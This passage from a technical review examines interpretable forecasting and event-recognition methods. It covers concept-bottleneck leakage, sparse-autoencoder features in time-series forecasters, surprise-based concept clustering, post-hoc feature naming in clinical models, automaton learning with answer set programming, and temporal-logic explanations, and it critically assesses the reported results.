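Extra information about degree is fairly harmless, but a concept score can also carry information about something else. Suppose the network in the driver example gives "tired" a score of 0.1 when a rested driver is on a clear road and 0.4 when a rested driver faces a blocked one. Both scores round to "not tired", so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But the head can use the difference between the scores to detect whether the road is blocked. Any check that only counts how often the concepts are right will miss this kind of leakage.

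Two papers from 2021, both summarised in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), drew attention to information leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues looked at which parts of an image influenced each concept and found that a concept predictor can be accurate without relying on the features that belong to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores let the head use information about other concepts or about the final answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

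Parisini and colleagues proposed a measure based on mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

```
leakage of a concept =
    (information its score gives about the outcome
     − information its true label gives about the outcome)
    ÷ total uncertainty about the outcome
```

They count negative values as zero and average over the concepts. A similar formula measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than the true labels do. On computer-generated images, they compared two models that got every concept and every final answer right. Supplying the correct concepts by hand didn't reduce one model's accuracy, but it reduced the other's by 67 percentage points because that model's head had been using something in the scores other than the concepts.

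They regard a loss like that as a sure sign of leakage in models with one score per concept, but not in models with a pair of vectors for each input, which can leak heavily and still respond well to corrections. ConceptTS, with its fixed vectors, behaves like the single-score models, so by this standard the rise to 23.33 indicates leakage. "Encoding degree" would then describe what leaked.

Their experiments also show that leakage grows when λ is small, when the concepts leave out something the task needs, and when the head is too simple for the true relationship. The last condition is a problem for anyone who wants a readable rule as the head, because the scores then encode the complexity that a simpler rule leaves out.

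Other leakage measures exist, but none is conclusive. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested theirs mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability varied with the classifier used to estimate it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the formula above to several designs and reported 0.052 for the one with single scores and 0.098 for the one with paired vectors. A third scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label directly from the image, without using its concepts. A low leakage score can therefore mean clean concepts or unused ones, so designers also need to test whether the forecast uses its concepts.

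### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to train the encoder and head separately and round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. The head then receives only what the operator can read. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep soft values but change the training. They argue that the usual method requires each component to contain its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. They add a penalty when a component's value differs from what the concept label alone would predict.

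In one experiment, models had to name an object's shape from concepts that did not determine it. An ordinary bottleneck was right 99.9% of the time. With the strictest penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%, while the concepts remained as accurate as before. Almost all of the ordinary model's success had therefore come from information that its concepts did not express. On bird photographs, where the concepts are more informative about the answer, the same penalty lowered accuracy by only about four points. The accuracy lost under a strict bottleneck is thus a rough measure of how incomplete the explanation was.

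Espinosa Zarlenga argues instead that some leakage is necessary when concepts are incomplete, because a model that cannot do its task is useless. The proposed model keeps the extra information, but its head is trained with correct concept labels filled in, so that corrections reliably help. With 22 of the 112 available bird concepts and 500 unnamed numbers, such a model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for one without leakage. Of the five concepts each model weighted most heavily for each species, the two shared 4.3 on average, about as many as two leak-free models trained from different starting points.

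This is a good answer to the complaint that leakage makes interventions useless, and the same training might fix the problem ConceptTS has with correct labels. It is a weaker answer for an operator who reads the concepts as the reason for a warning, because about 26 points of accuracy depend on unnamed numbers and the display doesn't show when those numbers decided the outcome. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts controlled leakage about the task, but never leakage between concepts. That seems right for operators, since a "tired" score containing hidden information about a blocked road is more misleading than an openly labelled remainder.

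Designers who keep a side channel should at least report how much it affects the predictions. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, replace the channel's content with something unrelated to the input and count how often the prediction stays the same. They also add a training penalty on the difference between the two predictions, which directly targets the channel's influence, the thing the operator needs to know. ConceptTS instead penalises the size of the numbers in the channel, but small numbers can still have a large effect if the decoder multiplies them by large weights.

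### Matching parts of a network to a simpler model

Some earlier time-series bottlenecks use statistical summaries or formulas of signal temporal logic instead of true-or-false statements, according to *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026). In *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024) trained parts of one layer in a forecasting transformer (a type of neural network common in language models) to resemble things people already understand.

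They divided the layer into three components. One had to resemble the output of an autoregressive model, which forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of past values, and another had to resemble the hour of the day. They left the third unconstrained so that it could learn anything else useful for the forecast, and removed the connection that let information bypass the layer. Training minimised a weighted average of the forecast error and the dissimilarity between the first two components and their assigned concepts. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely two representations match in which pairs of inputs are alike.

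No component stands for a statement, so an operator cannot judge any of them true or false. Van Sprang and colleagues can instead show a curve for each component by blanking out the other two. On electricity data, the component matched to the simple model produced a smooth, regular cycle, and the free one picked up fast variations such as a small second peak. The curves help show how the forecast divides up, although the free component is effectively a side channel.

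On four of the six datasets, including weather and exchange rates, the autoregressive model alone had a lower error than any version of the transformer. The transformer was more accurate only on electricity and road traffic. On the other four, an operator would do better to use the autoregressive model, and would then not need an explanation that compares the transformer to it.

Van Sprang and colleagues also used the hour-of-day component to correct for wrong timestamps. They fed the electricity model timestamps that were off by up to 23 hours, then replaced only that component's values with those for the correct time. In the feed-forward part of the layer, the replacement brought the error close to its original level. In the attention part, the replacement made forecasts worse when the clock was only slightly wrong, even though the attention component matched the hour of the day more closely,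 with a similarity of 0.99 against 0.77. How closely a component matches its name is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen when someone changes it.

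## Features discovered first and named afterwards

ConceptTS starts with a list of concepts and trains a network to recognise them. Designers can also let an algorithm find recurring patterns first and name them afterwards. The vocabulary can then include patterns that no one anticipated, and the designers don't have to label the training data. But training doesn't tie a pattern to its name, so they have to gather evidence afterwards that the name fits.

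### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A forecaster's internal state is a long list of numbers. Each number is hard to interpret alone because networks store many patterns as overlapping combinations of the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents this state using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers first used the method widely on language models.

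Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, applied it to Chronos-T5-Large, an older relative of Chronos-2 with 710 million parameters. At each point in the network, the state x has 1,024 numbers, and the autoencoder has 8,192 features:

```
z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
```

The first line encodes the state. The matrix W_enc gives every feature a score for how strongly it is present, and TopK keeps the 64 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second line decodes these scores into a reconstruction, x̂. Each feature has its own column of 1,024 numbers in W_dec, and x̂ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's score. The terms b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ and leaves the forecaster unchanged.

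The reconstruction is never perfect, which matters when researchers test what a feature does. A feature also varies in strength rather than being true or false, so a designer who wants to use it as a symbol has to choose a threshold as well as a name.

### Ten names for 49,152 features

Mishra ran Chronos on artificial series with known properties, such as trends, seasonal cycles, noise and level shifts (sudden, lasting steps), and used software to calculate the correlation between each feature's activity and each property. Mishra then named each feature after the property with the strongest correlation, or labelled it "unknown" if that correlation was below a threshold.

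Across six points in the network, only 8,462 of the 49,152 features, or 17.2%, received a name. The share ranged from 3.1% in the middle of the decoder, which produces the forecast, to 59.8% in the last layer of the encoder, which processes the past readings.

The unnamed features may still be meaningful, since the software could only choose from ten names fixed in advance. It could only label a feature that responded to public holidays as "unknown", or as whichever of the ten properties the feature resembled.

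Many features also share a name. In the middle layer of the encoder, 1,024 features are called "level shift up", so a rule that used this phrase would have to specify which of them it refers to. Fewer than ten features in that layer are called "level shift down". Forecasting presumably requires detecting drops as well as jumps, so this imbalance may come from the labelling rather than from Chronos.

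### Does every feature matter?

A name based on correlation doesn't show that the forecaster uses the feature. Mishra tested this by ablation, which meant setting one feature to zero, decoding the remaining features, putting the result back into Chronos and measuring how much worse the forecast became. Mishra measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole predicted distribution with the actual value and is lower for better forecasts. The test series came from a public benchmark of electricity transformer readings.

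Mishra also removed features cumulatively. The table compares the two tests for three encoder layers with 64 features each, and for a larger run with 200 features in the final layer.

| Encoder layer | Features with a name | Median rise in error, one feature removed | Largest rise, one feature removed | Error as features are removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.9% | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
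| Middle | 25.8% | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| Final | 59.8% | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| Final, larger run | 59.8% | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

A much smaller share of features had names in the layer where ablation did the most damage than in the final layer, where removing 64 features together improved the forecasts. Mishra suggests that the final layer contains features that help with other kinds of data but not with these series. However, the improvement disappeared in a larger run with four times as many test windows, so it may not be a real effect.

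All 392 single ablations increased the error, and Mishra concludes that Chronos uses every feature tested. The larger run, which supplied 200 of the 392, suggests that the increases may have another cause. They averaged 2.37 in that run with a standard deviation of only 0.03, and 200 different features are unlikely to matter almost equally. Removing all 200 together also added nothing to the error, which is even harder to explain if each feature's removal alone adds 2.37.

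Both results make sense if the autoencoder itself causes the damage. Suppose the unmodified model has an error of about 1.2, and replacing its state with the imperfect reconstruction raises this to about 3.6. Every ablation then appears to add about 2.4 to the error, whichever feature it removes. The starting errors in the last column support this. They differ by layer (7.05, 2.61 and 3.62), but an unmodified model has the same error whichever layer will be edited, so these figures must already include some effect of the autoencoder.

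The largest effects in the early and middle layers are too big to dismiss this way, and removing 64 features together there clearly hurts, so some of those features probably matter a great deal. But the exact sizes of the effects are doubtful, because the only evidence for these two layers comes from small runs. In the final layer, the standard deviation of the effects fell from 2.07 in the small run to 0.03 in the larger one, which suggests that much of the variation in the small runs was noise. In the middle layer, removing one feature added 38.61 to the error, yet removing 64 left a total error of only 25.32.

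### Measuring against the reconstruction

The remedy is to compare the forecast without a feature with the forecast from the full reconstruction, as Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, do:

```
sensitivity of feature i =
    average of (forecast error from the reconstruction without i
                − forecast error from the full reconstruction)
```

A feature's score is the error without that feature minus the error with the full reconstruction. Both forecasts pass through the autoencoder, so the error the autoencoder adds cancels out, leaving the effect of removing the feature. If the error is 1.20 for the original model, 3.59 with the full reconstruction and 3.60 without one feature, that feature scores 0.01 instead of the 2.40 it would get from a comparison with the original model. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) separates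 the same two effects in language models by comparing interventions that change the output by equal amounts.

Liu and Xie include the sensitivity score in a set of six diagnostics:

| Diagnostic | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does the reconstruction preserve the forecaster's state? | Reconstruction error |
| Coherence | Is the feature active in consistent contexts? | How concentrated its activity is in particular variables and periods |
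| Calibration | Does its strength follow something measurable in the signal? | Fit to the best match among eight shape statistics, such as slope or volatility |
| Forecast sensitivity | Does removing it change the forecast error? | The score above |
| Hidden control | Does the effect depend on the autoencoder? | Subtracting the feature's contribution from the original state instead |
| Input baselines | Does it add anything to simpler explanations? | Comparison with methods that score parts of the input |

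As with the five tests for a rule, a feature can pass one of these and fail another.

Liu and Xie's own autoencoder, TSAE, adapts the method to forecasters that divide each variable into short segments. Some features are shared by all variables, while others belong to only one. The encoder computes separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is, because the usual penalty that limits the number of active features also shrinks their strengths. Training also penalises features that switch on or off between neighbouring segments with similar readings. A final stage of training keeps forecasts made from the reconstruction close to the original forecasts.

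On four datasets, three from electricity transformers and one of weather, TSAE preserved the forecasts of the forecaster PatchTST better than four other autoencoders did. Its forecast discrepancy was 4.3% to 26.4% lower than that of the next best autoencoder. The comparison favours TSAE somewhat, because only TSAE had a final training stage that targets this discrepancy. On another forecaster, DLinear, an older autoencoder design did better than TSAE.

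TSAE did not have the highest correlation with the shape statistics on any of the four datasets. On one of them it scored 0.571, against 0.752 for the best rival. So although TSAE best preserves what the forecaster needs, its features are not the easiest to describe.

Individual features show the same gap. Liu and Xie picked two shared features as good examples, and these followed the steepness of the signal with correlations of 0.74 and 0.72. A correlation of 0.74 accounts for only about 55% of the variation in a feature's strength. Removing shared features that matched a shape moved the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing equally active features that matched less well, so the features that are harder to name still had around half as much influence. For features belonging to a single variable, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 on another.

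*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot et al., 2026) applies an autoencoder to the input series instead of the forecaster's internal state, so the method works even when the forecaster's internals are secret. Its faithfulness score measures how far the prediction moves from the original one when the relevant features are removed and the series is rebuilt. A poor reconstruction could also raise this score, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause of the high score, because dropping the part of training that keeps predictions from the reconstruction accurate lowered the score from 2.12 to 1.31.

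### Cutting a signal where a forecaster is surprised

Clustering offers another way to build a vocabulary, by dividing signals into segments and grouping those that behave alike. The difficulty is knowing where to cut before knowing which patterns to look for. ConceptTime, the method that Abeywickrama and colleagues propose, solves this with a small forecaster that predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next reading of each channel. Once trained, this forecaster stays fixed. Its surprise at the actual reading x is:

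```
surprise = average over channels of ½ × (log σ² + (x − μ)² / σ²)
```

If the forecaster predicts 20 with a standard deviation of 1 and the reading is 23, the surprise is 4.5. With a standard deviation of 3, the same reading gives a surprise of 1.6. Surprise is highest when the forecast has a small standard deviation and a large error, which often means that the signal's behavior has changed.

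The software places a fixed number of cuts in the recording where their total surprise is highest, while keeping each segment's length within set limits. It describes each segment by what the forecaster predicted, the shape of its errors and when the surprise occurred. A clustering algorithm then sorts these descriptions into 8, 16 or 32 groups, which serve as the concepts. A small classifier uses how strongly each segment belongs to each group to label the whole recording.

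ConceptTime contains a forecaster but is itself a classifier. It identifies, for example, what someone carrying a phone is doing or whether a brain recording shows a seizure. It also needs the complete recording to place its cuts, so a system that warned of future events would have to place them differently.

Two segments that look identical can fall into different groups, because a flat stretch is expected after a quiet period and surprising after a spike. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that this makes the groups more useful than groups based on shape. In their phone experiment with six activities, they kept the same segments and 32 groups and changed only how they described the segments. Accuracy was 87.7% with the forecaster's predicted means and variances and 42.7% with statistics about the shape of the raw signal.

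That gap of 45 points probably overstates the value of surprise. The most accurate description has a separate predicted mean and variance for each of the phone's nine channels, and a good forecaster's average prediction is close to the average of the signal. All the other kinds of description together have only 16 numbers, however many channels there are. On the two datasets with a single channel, the gap was much smaller, at 96.4% against 94.6% for seizures and 74.4% against 59.0% for sleep stages. Adding the statistics on errors and surprise to the phone description lowered its accuracy slightly, to 85.7%.

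Abeywickrama and colleagues also describe the concepts as immune to leakage, because the groups are formed without class labels. This removes one source of leakage, but the classifier receives exact degrees of membership, which can leak information in the same way as soft concept scores.

### When the vocabulary does not fit the signal

A fixed vocabulary has no word for something new. ConceptTime's classifier sees only how close a segment is to each group relative to the others, so a segment far from every group can still appear to belong firmly to the nearest one. A separate score uses the actual distances:

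```
coverage = exp(−average distance to the nearest group / typical distance)
```

The typical distance is the median in the training data. A recording at that distance scores about 0.37, and one twice as far away scores about 0.14. An operator could use a low score as a sign that the named concepts describe the signal poorly, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

The score worked well on artificial disturbances but less well on real ones. When Abeywickrama and colleagues added noise to the phone recordings, it ranked a noisy recording as less well covered than a clean one 86% to 99% of the time, depending on the amount of noise. For real changes in a machine's operating conditions, the figure averaged only 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Catching 95% of the recordings from changed conditions would mean also flagging about 72% of the ordinary ones. The score still did better than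 the classifier's own confidence, but it would raise too many false alarms for most control rooms.

Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that a familiar pattern can still be misclassified, so high coverage doesn't mean that the classification is right. On the seizure data, the classifier's confidence separated its correct answers from its mistakes much better than coverage did. They also warn that a group may reflect a sensor fault as easily as an event in the patient or machine. They leave people to decide what each group means, and they do not test the names.

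### What a later name can support

The best evidence about feature names comes from intensive care. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, study models that use a patient's first 48 hours of data to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. Each feature of their autoencoder combines a small set of clinical variables with up to four time windows.

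A language model named each feature based on its three most heavily weighted variables, how it related to death, and up to 20 example patients, including whether they died. The names were two to six words long, such as "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output). Four experienced clinicians rated 30 of these names, and their average scores ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. They objected most often to names that were too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for a feature whose variables could not distinguish types of shock.

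The clinicians saw the same evidence as the language model, so their ratings show that the names fit that evidence, but not that the feature responds to kidney injury in new patients. The examples were the highest-ranked for each feature, so they reveal little about patients who had kidney injury but in whom the feature stayed inactive. The language model's input also included which patients had died, so a name such as "Effective Mechanical Ventilation with Adequate Oxygenation" may partly restate the outcome.

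A feature's name can also hide variables that don't fit it. "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" includes a type of insulin among its three main variables, perhaps only because many of these patients had diabetes. "Sustained Hemodynamic Stability" gives weight to a heart-failure marker that nobody had measured in any of the example patients.

Yeo and colleagues then tested how much the names contribute to an explanation. A language model wrote explanations of individual predictions, either from the named features or from a ranked list of the most important measurements. A second language model judged which explanation identified clinical concepts better. It chose the named features in 33 cases and the measurements in 15, with two ties. Without the names, the result was 24 to 23. When a language model first summarised the measurements in its own words, the judge chose the measurements 39 to 11.

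So most of the advantage came from the wording. The clinicians also preferred the explanations with named features on this question, by 39 to 4. But when they were asked which explanation was more faithful to its source, their majority verdict was a tie in 42 of 50 cases.

A feature's name may also no longer fit after retraining. When Yeo and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points and paired similar features, 77% of the pairs shared at least two of their three main variables, but the strengths of the paired features across patients correlated at only 0.41. The old name might still suit the new feature's variables, even though the feature responds to noticeably different patients.

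Names given to features after their discovery are most useful as guesses about which features to test. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) uses existing annotations to help vet candidate features related to time in language models that make forecasts. The next step is to fix a feature at a chosen value and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This test is necessary because a feature with a clear meaning may not affect that behaviour. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a gap in language models between how interpretable features are and how useful they are for steering the output.

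Intervening on a feature does not settle whether its name is right. Oublal and colleagues, who write that "sparsity is a regularizer, not an explanation", connect features to names with a separate classifier, trained on examples that contain a concept chosen by a person and on others picked at random. Similarly, a designer who wants to put "kidney injury" into a warning rule needs to set a threshold for the feature and count false alarms and missed cases among patients whom doctors have diagnosed independently. This requires the labelling that discovery was meant to avoid, but only for the few features that the rule uses.

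## How event patterns are learned from data

Even with good symbols, a system needs a rule that connects them to the event. An expert can write one, but often nobody knows the pattern in advance, or it shifts as conditions change. A learning program takes past sequences of symbols, each labeled with whether the event occurred, and searches for a rule that separates the sequences with the event from those without it.

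Katzouris and Paliouras, of Demokritos, the centre behind EVENFLOW's explanation tool, describe such a program in *Learning Automata-Based Complex Event Patterns in Answer Set Programming* (2022). Their running example uses computer simulations of tumours under different drug combinations. Most combinations fail and each simulation takes a lot of computing, so a rule that detects failures early would free the machines for better candidates. Three signals describe each simulation: the numbers of living cells, necrotic cells (killed by the drug) and apoptotic cells (dying through programmed cell death).

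### Searching for the cheapest automaton

The program first turns numbers into letters by dividing each signal's range into ten bins, from a for the lowest values to j for the highest. A guard is a condition such as "living cells are at least e", "living cells are not at b" or "there are fewer living cells than necrotic ones". People supply these types of conditions, and the program selects which to use and where.

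A candidate transition consists of a starting state, a guard and a destination. Three signals, ten letters and the three kinds of condition above give 66 possible guards. Three states give nine pairs of start and destination, so the program has 594 candidate transitions. Any selection from them is a possible automaton.

The search uses answer set programming, in which the programmer specifies what a valid solution looks like and the penalty for each flaw, and a general-purpose solver looks for the valid solution with the lowest total penalty. Some constraints are absolute; for instance, the automaton can never leave its accepting state. Others carry a penalty for each misclassified sequence, each transition and, optionally, each step the automaton takes before it accepts. This last penalty favours the early decisions that forecasting needs.

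In the 2022 version, the solver minimizes errors first and size second, so it selects a simpler automaton only when two have equal error penalties. A follow-up, *Answer Set Automata* by Katzouris and Paliouras, combines both in one score, with a penalty of 100 for each misclassified sequence and 1 for each condition in a guard. Either way, the solver will add a lot of complexity to fix a single error. The rule therefore stays short in large part because the user caps the number of states beforehand.

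The solver finds the best automaton if it has enough time and memory. But Hagedorn, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) note in *Active Learning of Symbolic Automata Over Rational Numbers* that finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard. No known method does this quickly in every case. Katzouris and Paliouras stopped the full search after one to five minutes and kept the best automaton found by then.

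### Four sequences and four automata

Suppose a program has to learn the driver rule from four sequences of images. To keep the example small, each image shows exactly one of three things: a tired driver, a fast driver, or neither, which counts as "normal".

| Sequence | Violation? |
|---|---|
| tired, fast | yes |
| normal, tired, fast | yes |
| fast, tired | no |
| tired, normal, fast | no |

The automaton stays in its current state unless the guard on a transition out of that state holds, and it signals a violation when it reaches its final state. The penalty is 100 for each error and 1 for each state and each transition.

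| Rule | States | Arrows | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast at any time | 2 | 1 | 2 | 203 |
| Tired, then fast at any later time | 3 | 2 | 1 | 105 |
| Tired, then fast, but a normal image in between resets the automaton | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Tired, then fast, but a normal image in between rules out any later violation | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The last two rules both fit the data perfectly but give different results for "tired, normal, tired, fast", a sequence the program has never seen. The solver chooses the correct rule only because of the penalty for the extra state. An operator who sees the chosen rule cannot tell that another rule, which gives different results for some sequences, scored only one point worse.

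The same penalties make the program sensitive to bad labels. Suppose someone adds the sequence "normal, fast" and marks it as a violation by mistake. Keeping the three-state automaton now carries a total penalty of 106. A four-state automaton with six arrows fits all five sequences with a penalty of 10, so the solver will drop the correct rule. The new automaton treats speeding after an initial normal image as a violation.

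Katzouris and Paliouras give a similar example with one promising and one unpromising simulation. One automaton accepts when living cells fall below necrotic cells. A smaller one uses thresholds for living and apoptotic cells and decides two steps earlier. Without the reward for early decisions, the solver can also return a single-state automaton that only checks that apoptotic cells are never at level f. All three automata classify both simulations correctly, but a biologist would draw a different reason from each.

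### Scores and rule sizes

The smaller tumour dataset has 644 simulations, of which about 20% are promising, and the larger has 50,000. A third dataset has 5,249 sequences of 30 readings from nine vessels near the French port of Brest. Each sequence is labelled by whether the vessel eventually entered the port. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of events caught), with 1 being a perfect score.

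| Data | Guards | F1 | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 644 simulations | single letters only | 0.902 | 3 | 53 |
| 644 simulations | comparisons | 0.968 | 3 | 5 |
| 50,000 simulations | single letters only | 0.852 | 3 | 12 |
| 50,000 simulations | comparisons | 0.942 | 3 | 8 |
| Vessels | single letters only | 0.892 | 3 | 15 |
| Vessels | comparisons | 0.952 | 3 | 8 |

Guards that make comparisons produced shorter and more accurate rules. For example, the guard "living cells are at least e" replaces six transitions that each name one letter. On a version of the small dataset with living cells only, the answer set method scored 0.89 with three states and 35 transitions. Two widely used older algorithms, RPNI and EDSM, scored 0.70 and 0.72, with 12 or 13 states and nearly 300 transitions.

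An automaton with three states and five transitions is about as large as the driver automaton, so it should pass the size test. But a biologist would need a key that converts letters back into cell counts to understand "at least e". Katzouris and Paliouras left neural networks out of the comparison because they ruled out black boxes where interpretability is crucial, so their results don't show whether the readable rule is less accurate than a neural network, or by how much.

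The method needs only one label per sequence, so nobody has to mark when the event occurs. But it needs its input as symbols, which for video must come from annotators or a trained network. Boura and Katzouris, in *Neuro-symbolic Complex Event Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, used existing annotations of each vehicle's actions and lane to learn a four-state automaton that recognizes overtaking with an F1 of about 0.87.

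### Revising a rule as data arrive

The time and memory for a full search grow exponentially with the size of the task, so on large datasets the program works through small batches. It keeps the best automaton so far and runs the solver to revise it when it makes too many errors on a new batch. Removing an existing transition carries a penalty equal to the number of positive sequences accepted through it minus the number of negative ones. The solver therefore tends to keep transitions that mostly produce correct alarms and remove those that mostly produce false ones. The program tests the best few revisions on the whole training set and adopts one only if it improves the overall score.

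On the 644 simulations, learning in batches lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.924 and added two transitions. That seems reasonable for a method that can also handle 50,000 simulations, where RPNI and EDSM ran out of memory.

*Answer Set Automata* replaces the step-by-step revisions with a tree search that explores several lines of revision. It also lets the solver build guards by combining simpler conditions. The search can be restricted to deterministic automata, which are in only one state at a time. Katzouris and Paliouras consider these much easier to interpret, since a reader of a nondeterministic automaton may have to follow several states at once. However, the program keeps the guards from overlapping by adding conditions such as "and the guard to state 2 does not hold", so a reader has to look up one guard to understand another.

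### STELLE and its formulas

Ferfoglia and colleagues take a different approach in STELLE, a system that classifies complete time series and explains each classification with a formula of signal temporal logic. It works in five steps:

1. Software generates random formulas of limited length and keeps those that behave differently from one another on sample signals.
2. For each new series, STELLE computes how closely the series aligns with every formula.
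3. It multiplies each result by a measure of how unusual the series' robustness score for that formula would be in the other classes.
4. A small neural network turns these products into a classification.
5. To explain the result, software traces the class score back to the formulas, keeps those that account for 80% of the total relevance, and joins them with "and".

In one explanation that STELLE gives for a dataset of hand gestures, the second channel reaches at least 2.156 at some point between steps 30 and 40. Anyone can check this on a plot. However, before STELLE prints a formula, it adjusts the thresholds to separate the classes better and negates the formula if it is false for the series, so the printed formula can differ from the one the network used. A neural network makes the decision and other software edits the explanation afterwards, although Ferfoglia and colleagues call the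 model interpretable by design.

STELLE averaged 64% accuracy across ten public datasets, while at least five of the twenty conventional methods compared with it averaged 76% or more. Ferfoglia and colleagues describe this as no substantial loss, which seems to understate a gap of at least 12 points. They then examined the explanations on three datasets where the analysis ran fastest. In the table, length is the average number of symbols in a formula.

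| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Length, one correct prediction | Length, whole class | Share of the class that its formula catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 96% | 9.1 | 30.2 | 50.0% |
| ERing | 84% | 3.8 | 8.7 | 66.7% |
| Epilepsy | 94% | 9.2 | 101.8 | 74.6% |

The explanations of single predictions are short enough to read. The formulas for whole classes are mostly too long, and they miss between a quarter and a half of the series they should describe. The accuracy is the network's, and someone who used the class formulas instead would make considerably less accurate predictions.

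Every explanation of a single prediction was a formula that perfectly separated its series from the training series of other classes. This is a weak test, because the training sets contain only 30 to 137 series and the software can tune the thresholds. The separation was perfect even for misclassified series, so the explanation of a wrong prediction can look as good as that of a correct one. On BasicMotions, explanations of wrong predictions were about twice as long as those of correct ones, which might alert a careful reader, but on Epilepsy they averaged 9.7 symbols, compared with 9.2 for correct predictions.

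### Learning a rule and one of its symbols together

*Online Learning Probabilistic Event Calculus Theories in Answer Set Programming* (Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras, 2021) describes a system that learns weighted event-calculus rules from a data stream. Such systems are usually given relations such as "close", which someone has already defined by choosing a distance. Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026) also tried to learn what counts as "close" in *XLOG*, a technical paper from the company Brainyblaze Dynamics.

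One experiment used CAVIAR, a set of surveillance videos with labels for when two people are meeting. A small network receives the coordinates of both people and outputs a probability that they are close. The software scores each candidate rule by how well it explains the meeting labels, then passes the error back through the rule to the network. The network therefore learns closeness without being given a distance threshold or labels for closeness.

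In the simpler version of the task, the rules decide for each moment whether a meeting is under way. The search found the same two rules in all three rounds of testing:

```
meeting if both people are inactive and close
meeting if both people are active and close
```

The learned version of "close" had an average F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the hand-set version. The two versions scored the same in two rounds, so the whole advantage comes from the third.

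The second version used the event calculus, which needs rules for when a meeting starts and ends. With the hand-set relation, the F1 was 0.73. The search found the same starting rule, "both active and close", in all ten rounds but never found an ending rule, so every predicted meeting lasted until the pair left the camera's view. With the learned relation, the F1 fell to 0.001 because nine of the ten rounds produced no rule. Each round contained only a few meeting starts, and the learned detector caught too few for the search to accept a rule.

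Dubrovin and colleagues checked the one rule that this search produced against the true positions. The two people were close every time the rule fired, but it fired in only 27% of the cases where people were close. They conclude that the network had learned the geometric relation. An operator could trust this detector when it reports "close", but could not conclude that the people are apart when it doesn't. Some of the missed cases may also come from the rule itself, since it requires both people to be active. A network given only two people's coordinates could learn far fewer wrong meanings than one given the whole image, so the result is weak evidence that a network would learn a symbol such as "tired" correctly.

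More seriously, Dubrovin and colleagues found that some source videos appeared in both the training and test files of the standard dataset. When they removed duplicates and kept each family of scenes entirely on one side, the meeting rules with the hand-set relation detected none of the 1,812 meeting frames. One family of scenes contained 1,323 of those frames, and the search had learned a rule that fitted only that family. The rule was clearly worded, and "close" was a plain measurement of distance, but it was useless on new scenes, so readability does not protect against a bad split of the data.

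A second experiment, which used no neural relation, shows how much the learned pattern depends on the vocabulary. The task was to rebuild a hand-written rule for a rendezvous between two ships from 3,548 examples labelled by that rule. The search recovered most of the rule and caught 99% of cases, but about half of its alarms were false, for an F1 of 0.67. The vocabulary had no relation for ships staying together for at least 240 seconds, and adding one raised the F1 to 0.997. However, a forecaster could not use this relation when an encounter begins, because it is not yet known whether the encounter will last that long.

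Dubrovin and colleagues also tried leaving out the new relation and giving each rule a learned weight, which raised the F1 to 0.74. Three ways of training produced quite different weights. In one round, they gave the leading rule weights of 0.59, 0.65 and 0.84, yet all three versions made the same decision on every row. People who read these weights as the importance of each rule would see differences that had no effect on any alarm.

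### Extracting an automaton from a trained network

Sometimes a network already works and its owners want a rule that describes it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. They adapted L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987:

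1. The algorithm asks the network for its verdict on many chosen sequences.
2. It builds the smallest automaton that agrees with the answers.
3. A second program groups the network's internal states into rough regions, which gives another simplified model of the network, and looks for a sequence on which the two models disagree.
4. The network's own verdict settles the dispute. If the automaton was wrong, the algorithm corrects it. If the grouping was too coarse, the program splits a region.

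The process ends when the two models agree or time runs out. Agreement doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network, since both models could be wrong about the same sequence.

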